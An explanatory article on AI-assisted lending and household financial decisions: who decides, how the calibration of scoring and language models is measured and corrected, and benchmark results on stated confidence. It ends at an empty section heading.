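# AI-Assisted Financial Decisions: Presenting Options and Confidence So That People Keep Their Judgement

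## Who decides what when AI assists a financial choice

AI-assisted financial decision-making is the use of an AI system to inform a choice about money that a person still makes or approves. Most of this assistance comes from two kinds of system. A scoring model is a statistical or machine-learning model that returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default (fail to repay as agreed). A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers in text. Lenders have used scoring models for decades, while language models reached banks and households only in the last few years. Both can attach a confidence to their output, which is the probability, given in figures or words, that a prediction will come true or an answer is right. Firms often keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve the decision the system has prepared. Whether this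 helps depends a good deal on how the person uses the system's output.

### Two decisions

A bank loan officer must approve or refuse an application for a five-year loan of £10,000. The officer has the applicant's payslips, bank statements and explanation of a gap in employment, along with a scoring model's estimate of a 12% chance of default.

A household has come into £20,000. It owes money on a credit card and a mortgage, it has little in readily accessible savings, and one of the two adults may want to leave work and retrain. The adults ask an AI assistant built on a language model what to do with the money.

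Nobody can look up the right answer to either question when the decision is made. The borrower may repay for two years and then lose a job, so the bank learns of the default long after it approved the loan. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The household has even less to learn from. It will make a choice of this size only a few times, and even ten years later it will struggle to separate the quality of its decision from the effect of the markets.

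The goals also conflict. The bank wants the interest but fears the loss, and the applicant may be better off without a debt that would use up the monthly budget. In the household, money that pays off the card cannot also be kept for emergencies or invested for retirement. A forecast can inform these trade-offs, but it cannot determine how much the couple should value emergency savings relative to a better return in old age. And mistakes are hard to undo. The bank cannot easily recover money that the borrower has spent, and a household that invests everything has to sell at a loss if it needs cash after prices fall.

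### Five roles for the person

The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of how financial firms treat their customers, asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail finance, and published his review in July 2026. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes a spectrum of autonomy based on how the human's role changes. Mills took the spectrum from a scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is also based on the user's role. In the table below, the "Division of the work" column summarises Mills's definitions, and the last two columns apply them to the loan and the £20,000.

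| Role of the person | Division of the work | The loan | The £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI is mainly a tool that helps the person understand, analyse or complete a defined task | The officer reads the score beside the file and decides | The couple ask how a fixed-rate savings account works |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Officer and system go through the applicant's budget and test what a fall in income would do | Couple and assistant build a plan step by step |
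| Consultant | AI compares options, recommends actions or prepares decisions; the person gives guidance | The system recommends on every application; the officer guides the unusual ones | The assistant draws up a plan and asks the couple for their preferences |
| Approver | AI prepares or initiates actions; the person authorises key steps | The system prepares the approval or refusal; the officer signs it | The assistant fills in the transfers; the couple confirm them |
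| Observer | AI acts continuously within boundaries set in advance; the person monitors the results | The system lends within limits; the officer reviews the loan book | The assistant moves money between accounts; the couple read a log |

The word "consultant" causes confusion. In Mills's chapter on the spectrum, the human is the consultant and the AI leads, but his executive summary says that in the same role the AI compares and recommends "while the human decides". Someone who decides has the last word on the case, whereas someone who gives guidance states preferences and comments on drafts, and in the original scheme of Feng and colleagues may have no way to take over the work or edit the output directly. In an older scale, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a human calls on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such classifications, covers both this scale and the scheme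 with the user as consultant. A reader who meets the word in a summary should therefore check whether it refers to the human or the AI.

An officer who sees only a score on the screen is an operator. The bank can change that role without changing the model. Suppose it programs the screen to show "refuse" whenever the score passes 20%, and requires a written justification for every override, meaning a decision that departs from the recommendation. The officer still formally makes the decision, but accepting the recommendation is now easier than overriding it, so the role is close to that of an approver. Feng and colleagues consider the approver arrangement best for work with many low-stakes decisions, but a £10,000 loan is not low-stakes for the applicant. They also warn that approvers who lose interest may end up rubber-stamping recommendations.

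A more capable model need not change a loan officer's role, because who decides depends mostly on how the firm organises the work. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable system to consult its user before each step. Mills makes a related distinction between autonomy and automation. For example, a lender that adds AI to an already automated assessment of loan applications has not changed anyone's role.

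The household's role is less fixed. It begins as an operator, asking for explanations, and may be a collaborator ten minutes later. Mills expects the same application to go from informing consumers to comparing, recommending and eventually completing steps for them. A household can easily miss the change from consultant to approver. In Feng and colleagues' example, a research assistant set up for a consultant may ask what the user wants from the final report, while one set up for an approver picks a format and asks for confirmation. Similarly, an assistant could ask the couple what the £20,000 is for, or it could prepare a transfer for them to approve. Approving the transfer is quicker, but it skips the question of what the money is for, on which the whole choice depends.

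Most current use is towards the operator's end. In the Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, systems that can take actions through software tools. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that these agents mostly supported decisions that humans made and executed. Only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), and even with planned deployments included, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. These figures describe the firms that answered and may not represent the whole sector. Consumers mainly use AI in their finances for information or suggestions.

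Mills expects firms to automate most where tasks are routine and easy to reverse, which leaves people a part in decisions like these two. But he adds that firms must do more than say a person remains in the loop. They have to decide what that person is expected to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how their challenges are recorded. He notes that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

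### Calibration and resolution

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every confidence level, so that about 80% of the predictions it gives 80% confidence turn out to be correct. Calibration describes many cases together, so it is more useful to a bank with thousands of loans than to a couple with one sum of money. A single outcome can hardly show the couple whether "80% likely" was accurate.

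Resolution is how much confidence differs between cases with different outcomes. A model with good resolution gives high default probabilities to people who later default and low ones to people who repay.

A system can have perfect calibration and no resolution. If 100 of 1,000 applicants for the £10,000 loan will default, a model that gives every applicant the average risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of them default. But it is useless to the officer because it doesn't help distinguish one applicant's risk from another's.

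A sharper model gives a 5% default probability to 800 of the applicants, of whom 40 default, and 30% to the other 200, of whom 60 default. It is as well calibrated as the flat model, but its average score is 20% for the people who default and about 9% for those who repay, while the flat model gives both groups 10%. If the bank earns £1,500 on a repaid loan and loses £6,000 on a default, lending breaks even at a default probability of 20%, since 0.8 × £1,500 equals 0.2 × £6,000. With the flat model, the officer lends to everybody and the bank makes £750,000. With the sharper model, the officer refuses the 200 applicants scored at 30% and the bank makes £900,000.

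Resolution without calibration can fail too. Suppose the sharper model sorted people into the same two groups but gave them 2% and 12%. Both figures would fall below 20%, so the officer would lend to everybody again and the extra £150,000 would be gone.

Even the good version leads the officer to refuse 140 people who would have repaid, because the model cannot distinguish them from the 60 who would not. The officer sometimes can, by using private information, which means relevant facts that the officer has but the model lacks, such as the reason for a gap in employment. This is the best argument for having an officer, but it only works if the officer departs from the score in the right cases.

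### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the system's recommendation. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. A loan officer may distrust the system and follow it anyway because overriding it requires paperwork.

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Researchers usually aim for appropriate reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as relying on the advice when it helps and not relying on it when it doesn't. A designer who focuses only on over-reliance or only on under-reliance can reduce one by making the other worse. For instance, a warning on every recommendation might reduce over-reliance by making people ignore the system.

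Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, is one possible cause of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, links both automation bias and complacency to a belief that the system is superior.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is more accurate. It is one cause of under-reliance. The same study also mentions self-efficacy, here a person's belief that they can decide without advice. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may reject a score because they trust their own judgement, even if they have no particular feeling about algorithms.

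*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* argues that people who follow every recommendation of an accurate system are merely complying with it rather than relying on it appropriately. That seems right only if they had something to add. A loan officer who has no information beyond what the model uses, and judges less accurately, will do best by following it every time. If the officer has information the model lacks, following it every time wastes that information. So a high rate of agreement with the system is not evidence of good or bad judgement unless we also know what information the officer and the system each had.

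### Answer, advice, revision

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. Most of the evidence comes from studies that first ask people for their own decision. This design comes from research on advice between humans, where a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Studies with an AI as the advisor increased sharply around 2020.

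*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their own confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation. To check that they had read it, they were asked to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

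The comparison of the two answers gives the measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme from earlier work with four outcomes. Applied to an applicant whom the bank ought to refuse, they look like this:

| Officer's first answer | System's advice | Officer's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Correct self-reliance |
| Refuse | Approve | Approve | Over-reliance |
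| Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Correct AI reliance |
| Approve | Refuse | Approve | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance |

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. If a loan officer first puts the risk of default at 10%, sees a model's estimate of 30% and settles on 15%, the officer has moved a quarter of the way toward it. Researchers usually call this fraction the weight of advice.

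*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that trials in which a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice show nothing about reliance. If a loan officer and the model initially agree on 85 of 100 applicants, only the other 15 cases can be used to measure how much the officer relies on the model.

Uncertain results also make it harder to call a decision "right" or "wrong". Of the 800 applicants to whom the sharper model gave a 5% chance of default, 40 default. Approving them was still sensible given all the information available to the model. But an experiment that scores decisions by how the loans turned out will count an officer as over-reliant in each of those 40 cases if the officer first leaned towards refusal and then followed the model.

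The design also differs from both of the decisions it is meant to inform. The officer sees the score from the start and never commits to a first answer, while the couple turned to the assistant because they had no answer. People who have just written down an answer may defend it or may think harder, so the rates of reliance in these experiments may not carry over to a bank branch or a couple's home. The studies since 2020 have also typically used models that predict a single label, which a person can accept or reject. The advice on the £20,000 has three parts, which are to clear the card, keep three months' spending in cash and invest the rest. The couple may follow the first two and ignore the third, and it could be ten years before anyone can tell whether that was over-reliance, under-reliance or good judgement.

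## How scoring and forecasting models produce a confidence figure

A scoring model combines the details of an application, such as income, existing debts and past arrears, into a raw score z, which can be any number. In logistic regression, z is a weighted sum of those details. In gradient boosting, it is the sum of the outputs of many small decision trees. An S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns z into a number between 0 and 1, so a z of 0 becomes 50% and a z of −2.2 becomes about 10%. This puts the result in the range of a probability but doesn't make it accurate, so the lender has to check repayment records to find out whether about 10% of the people who score 10% default.

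### Event, recommendation or range

A percentage on a loan officer's screen could be the probability that an event such as default will happen, that the system's recommendation is right, or that an amount will fall within a range, as in "90% likely to recover between £3,100 and £4,900".

Designers can easily confuse the probability of an event with confidence in the recommendation based on it. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 30% chance of default, well above the bank's cut-off, so the system recommends refusal. The recommendation is good even though the applicant would probably have repaid. If the designers count a refusal as right only when the applicant would have defaulted, the screen will show "refuse, 30% confidence" and the officer may override it. If they show the chance of repayment instead, the screen will read "refuse, 70%", which looks like strong support for refusal even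 though the likelihood of repayment is the best argument against it.

With ranges, households may make a different mistake and read the stated probability as the chance of making money. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% range of £9,000 to £15,000 for a £10,000 investment after five years. That range includes losses of up to £1,000, and most of the remaining 10% may be larger losses.

The formal definition of calibration depends on which claim the figure makes. For an event, write f(X) for the probability the model gives to an applicant with details X, and Y = 1 if that applicant defaults. The model is calibrated if

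P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) instead defines calibration for the recommendation, as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, where Ŷ is the predicted answer, Y is the true answer and P̂ is the confidence in the prediction. This is a weaker requirement. Suppose a model makes 1,100 predictions with 90% confidence. It predicts "will repay" 1,000 times and is right 920 times, and it predicts "will default" 100 times and is right 70 times. The model meets the requirement because 990 of its 1,100 predictions, or 90%, are right, but only 70% of the applicants it gives a 90% risk of default actually default.

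### What a wrong figure costs

A lender offers £10,000 for one year at 12% interest. If the borrower repays, the lender earns £1,200. If the borrower defaults, it loses 60% of the loan, or £6,000. Leaving aside the lender's own costs, the expected profit at default probability p is

£1,200 × (1 − p) − £6,000 × p = £1,200 − £7,200p,

which is zero at p = 1/6, or about 16.7%.

The lender expects to make £480 on a loan to an applicant scored at a 10% chance of default. If 20% of such applicants actually default, it should expect to lose £240 on each loan. Over 1,000 loans, the expected profit of £480,000 becomes an expected loss of £240,000.

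Some errors do less harm. If the true risk is 15%, the lender earns an average of £120 per loan instead of £480, but approving the loan was still right because 15% is below the break-even point. A lender that sets each borrower's interest rate by risk has less room for error. It needs to charge 15% interest to break even on a 20% risk, so 12% would have been too low. Overestimates of risk are harder to notice. If the model gives 20% to people whose true risk is 10%, the lender turns away loans that would have earned an average of £480 each, and it never learns that most of them would have been repaid.

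### Measuring calibration error

Scores vary continuously, so there are rarely enough people with exactly the same score to check it against their default rate. Analysts therefore group nearby scores into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A reliability diagram plots the average score in each bin against the share of people in it who defaulted. For a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal, and a point above it means the model understated the risk. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many cases are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of people.

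Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |oₘ − pₘ|,

where bin m has nₘ of the n cases, an average score of pₘ and an observed default rate of oₘ. Take the earlier model that gave 2% to 800 applicants and 12% to the other 200, when their default rates were really 5% and 30%. The gaps are 3 and 18 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.06, or six points.

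A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still lead to expensive mistakes, because errors within a bin can cancel out. If 100 applicants score 12% and 20 of them default, while another 100 score 18% and 10 of them default, a bin from 10% to 20% has an average score and a default rate of 15%, so the gap is zero. But a lender that breaks even at a default rate of 16.7% would approve the first group, which loses money, and refuse the second, which would have been profitable.

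### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower is better. If the cases fall into groups that share a score, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

Here pₖ is the score of group k, oₖ is its default rate and ō is the default rate overall. The first part measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, lowers the total when the groups' default rates differ from the average. The last, base uncertainty, depends only on how common default is, so no model can change it.

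The table applies both measures to the three models of the earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 applicants default.

| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 10% for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sharper, 5% and 30% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Same groups, 2% and 12% | 0.0072 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0872 | 0.06 |

The Brier score can distinguish the sharper model from the useless flat one, which ECE cannot do. But it also ranks the third model above the flat one, although both lead the lender to approve everybody and make the same profit. This happens because the Brier score averages over all possible cut-offs, while this lender uses only one. A bank that wants to know whether a model's errors matter should also check the default rate among applicants who score near the bank's break-even point.

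### Recalibration

A lender can often correct a model's probabilities without changing the model. The lender fits a rule that converts the model's scores into more accurate probabilities, using loans that played no part in training and whose outcomes are known. Machine-learning researchers took a strong interest in this after Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident. On a set of images in 100 categories, a small, older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, but a 110-layer network's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Their explanation was that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce its measured loss by raising its confidence. This evidence comes from images and text, and lenders mostly use other kinds of model.

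Platt scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b). The lender chooses a and b to best fit the known outcomes, usually by minimising log loss, a penalty that grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. With a = 1, the correction multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same amount. For instance, b = 0.81 multiplies them by 2.25, which moves a score of 10% to 20% and 5% to about 10.6%.

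Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. It fits the step function that comes closest to the outcomes without ever decreasing. Suppose a model predicts default risks of 5%, 10% and 15% for three groups of 100 borrowers each, and 4, 14 and 10 of them default. The last two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 12%, while the first group gets 4%. This flexibility helps with irregular errors, but merging groups can reduce resolution. If nobody in the lowest group defaults, the method gives that group a default probability of zero, and a single later default there makes the log loss infinite, a problem that *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) notes.

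Temperature scaling divides z by a constant, T, which the lender again fits to known outcomes. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports that neural networks are commonly overconfident, so the best T is typically above 1, which makes probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%, and a 10% default risk becomes 25%. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. It suits default prediction less well because, with two outcomes, it can only move every probability towards 50% (T above 1) or away from it (T below 1). After a general rise in defaults, a lender would need to raise the estimated risk of borrowers on both sides of 50%, which no value of T can do.

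*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, judging each by how much it improved the Brier score. Recalibration cannot add information to a model's scores, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and the measure penalises methods that lose resolution. Smooth methods did better than those that sort scores into bins. Platt scaling and two close relatives did best on average for yes-or-no outcomes.

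The result most relevant to lenders comes from 832 experiments with widely used models on tables of data, the kind lenders hold. No recalibration method consistently beat leaving the model alone, and some made it worse. Recalibration had clearer benefits for newer models on tables and for image classifiers.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) seems to contradict this, since isotonic regression was the best method for four of its five models. But the study used one dataset, on customers leaving a telephone company, and several of its models were trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which distorts probabilities and so left more to correct. Even there, Platt scaling slightly worsened models that were already well calibrated. A lender should therefore test recalibration on held-out loans and keep the original scores if the Brier score does not improve.

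### Conformal prediction

When the forecast is an amount, a lender can use conformal prediction to put a range around it. The 60% loss in the loan example is itself a forecast: the lender expects to recover £4,000 of the £10,000 after a default. Suppose it has records of 99 defaulted loans that its recovery model has never seen, and wants a range that contains the true amount 90% of the time. The procedure in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, then works like this:

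1. Forecast the recovery on each of the 99 loans and record the error, ignoring its sign.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the coverage and round up. Here (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so take the 90th smallest error. Say it is £900.
4. Add and subtract that error from each new forecast. A forecast of £4,000 becomes a range of £3,100 to £4,900.

The range of possible recoveries affects the approval decision. If the lender recovers £3,100, it loses £6,900 and the break-even default probability falls to 14.8%. If it recovers £4,900, the break-even probability rises to 19%. So even if an applicant's default risk is exactly 17%, whether the loan is worth making depends on how much the lender would recover.

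The method works because the new loan's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the new loan to come from the same population as the 99 old ones and to be independent of them. A bad model produces wider ranges because its errors are larger, but the ranges still contain the true value 90% of the time.

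The 90% is an average over all cases. If the range covers 95% of salaried borrowers, who make up 80% of the total, and 70% of self-employed borrowers, who make up the rest, overall coverage is 90%. Someone reviewing a self-employed borrower's file would be wrong to rely on that figure. One remedy is to have the model forecast a low and a high value for each borrower and use the same ranking of errors to widen or narrow the gap between them. Uncertain cases then get wider ranges, but the 90% is still guaranteed only on average.

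The same method can produce prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers instead of ranges. For a loan, the set may be "repay", "default" or both.

### Changing economic conditions

Recalibration and conformal prediction assume that future cases will resemble past ones. This assumption often fails in credit, because the share of borrowers who default changes with the economy and with the lender's policies.

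Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, measured the effect on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers as well as before. The chance that a random defaulter scored higher than a random repayer was 61% to 65% on 2013 loans and 62% to 66% on 2016 loans. But the probabilities were off by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. An error of that size would be enough to turn the £10,000 loan scored at 10% from a profit into a loss.

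Adding one constant to every raw score removed 64% to 93% of this calibration error. However, Shoeibi and colleagues chose the constant using the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when making the loans, so the result doesn't show that anybody could have found the correction in time. It is also unclear how much of the rise in defaults was due to the economy. The public data leave out loans that were still running, and among recent loans, those that defaulted are more likely to have closed than those being repaid on schedule, so part of the rise could come from this selection.

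Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of keeping a model up to date from 2010 to 2018. The average ECE was 3.5 points for a model they never updated, 2.6 with yearly recalibration and 2.5 with yearly retraining. Retraining also improved the ranking of borrowers, while recalibration did not and made the model's performance less steady from year to year. These figures deserve only modest weight, because the preprint gives inconsistent values for some of its settings. The test also corrects each year's scores with the outcomes of the previous year's loans, but a lender whose loans run for three or five years would not yet know most of those outcomes.

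### Refused applicants

A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so its records contain few people like the applicants it usually refuses. Its model's figures for those applicants are therefore largely extrapolation.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data to measure the problem. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. Among these randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. Much of that gap exists because the screening worked, but it becomes a problem when the lender tests a model on accepted borrowers and assumes that the result holds for everyone who applies. Brier scores estimated this way were off by about 0.03, compared with a true value of about 0.18.

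One response is reject inference, which means guessing the missing outcomes and adding them to the training data. The best version that Kozodoi and colleagues tried improved the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.176, while assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted worsened it to 0.235. The other response is to leave the model unchanged and evaluate it more accurately. The researchers randomly assigned provisional outcomes to refused applicants, based on a prior estimate of each one's risk, and averaged over many draws. This cut the error in the estimated Brier score from about 0.03 to 0.007, so they consider better evaluation the more promising route.

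Both responses depend on assumptions that the lender's records cannot confirm. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. The paper concludes that the data cannot determine what reject inference tries to correct.

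Loan officers can make the gap harder to fill. Suppose officers refuse applicants with a court judgment for debt, which the model does not take into account. At each score, the accepted borrowers are then safer than the refused ones for a reason missing from the data, so a model trained on the accepted borrowers will understate the risk at that score for anyone the officers have not checked. If the bank later automates approval because the model looks accurate, it will lose the screening that this apparent accuracy depended on. Recording the reason for every override would at least let the bank add that information to the model.

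### Different groups of borrowers

A model can be calibrated across all borrowers but wrong for each group within them. If a score of 15% covers equal numbers of people with true risks of 12% and 18%, the average is right, but the lender in the example makes money on one group and loses money on the other. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures this as the difference in outcomes between groups with the same score.

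Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, looked for such differences in 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same information, without race or gender. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it understated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated the risk of women. Consistent with these errors, the platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to the other three groups. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's real score had the same errors. One weakness is that the platform inferred gender from names, and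 race from names and addresses.

When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their substitute model, the miscalibration disappeared, and the model's ability to rank borrowers barely changed. US lending law forbids lenders from using such a model. A lender could look for permitted information that explains the difference, but the researchers doubt it would be easy to find.

### Long horizons

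Even a lender with many loans may have little evidence about calibration. If 100 borrowers are correctly scored at 10% risk, chance alone can easily produce a default rate anywhere from 4% to 16%, so the lender cannot distinguish a true risk of 10% from one of 15%. With 10,000 borrowers whose defaults are independent, the likely range narrows to 9.4% to 10.6%. But defaults are not independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. The 1.35 million loans in Rahman and Tabassum's data cover only nine yearly test periods, and the uncertainty ranges for their measure of year-to-year steadiness overlap across all the updating policies.

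Forecasts of long-term investment returns are based on even less data. Conformal prediction needs at least nine past cases for a 90% range, and with exactly nine it uses the largest error among them. For a household saving for retirement, a range for the next ten years would require nine separate ten-year periods, or 90 years of market history going back to 1936. The method would also have to treat the 1930s and the 2020s as draws from the same population. Overlapping periods add cases but little information, because the decade starting in 2010 shares nine years with the one starting in 2011. Forecasters can instead simulate many possible decades from monthly returns, but the width of the range then depends on how they assume one month's return is related to the next.

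## How language models state confidence

A lender can check a scoring model's probabilities against repayment records, but a language model's answer often has no probability to check. An assistant may tell the couple with £20,000 to clear their credit card first without saying how likely that advice is to be right. They can't judge this from how fluent the answer is, because wrong answers can be just as fluent as right ones. Developers have four main ways to get a confidence figure. They can read the probabilities the model computes for its own words, compare several answers to the same question, ask the model for a figure, or train it with a reward for accurate figures.

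### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to 100%, and use the chosen letter's share as the confidence. The model has to answer only once, and the method takes almost no extra computation, but most providers of leading commercial models don't give access to the probabilities.

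A token probability measures how likely a piece of wording is, so it is a poor guide to truth when the same advice could be worded in many ways. Token probabilities also work badly with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Once those steps end in "so it must be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning is wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in a small model that answered questions by combining facts from several passages. Its answer-token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 36 percentage points. Yet the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in that test, so recalibration might have made them useful.

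### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a developer can ask the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. If eight of ten recommend paying off the credit card first, the confidence is 80%. With longer answers, software first has to group those that mean the same thing. The method works on any model, but it costs about ten times as much as a single answer.

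Agreement among repeated answers shows only that the model is consistent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (Zhao, Sun and Xu, 2026) points out that repeated answers may share the same error. A model that has learned an outdated tax rule could repeat it ten times. Agreement is even less informative about preferences. Ten recommendations to keep three months' spending in cash would not show that three months suits this couple.

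*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that bases a model's confidence on its track record. The system finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often it was right. It then shows the model examples from this record, asks for a revised confidence figure, and averages that figure with the past success rate. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this method separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as measuring agreement among ten sampled answers, while generating only one answer. A bank could build such a record for questions whose answers its staff can check, such as those about fees or eligibility. For ten-year investment plans, it would have to wait ten years for the first results.

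### ConfidenceBench

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model and any kind of answer, and adds only a few words. But the model generates the figure as text, just like the rest of its answer, so "85%" may have little to do with how often the model is right.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests these figures by putting 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, to 15 models. The test has 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers kept the questions private so that they could not end up in training data.

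Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The main measure was the Brier score. Refusals and unreadable answers counted as random guesses with 25% confidence, which score 0.1875 on average.

| Model or person | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 |
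| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 12.4 |
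| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as best calibrated by Brier score, but its lead disappears when the scores are rounded. Expected calibration error (ECE) is better evidence. By that measure, five models did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and GPT-5 at standard reasoning was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between accuracy and calibration is clearer with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were almost equally accurate even though Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as large.

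Two models beat the human tester on the Brier score, but only by 0.002, which is less than the typical variation between runs of the same model. The models were also right more often, which lowers the score by itself. The tester was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5% confidence. By adjusting their confidence for each question, they scored 0.105, about half that. The same comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives a smaller drop, from 0.143 to 0.103, so the tester was better than the model at telling which answers they knew, even though they knew fewer.

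That person was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The test also covers only short English questions with one correct option, and outsiders cannot inspect the private questions. Still, it does show that a firm shouldn't assume a smaller or newer model is as well calibrated as related models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models in the test, yet its Brier score was worse than the random guesser's in all four categories.

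### Overconfidence and habitual figures

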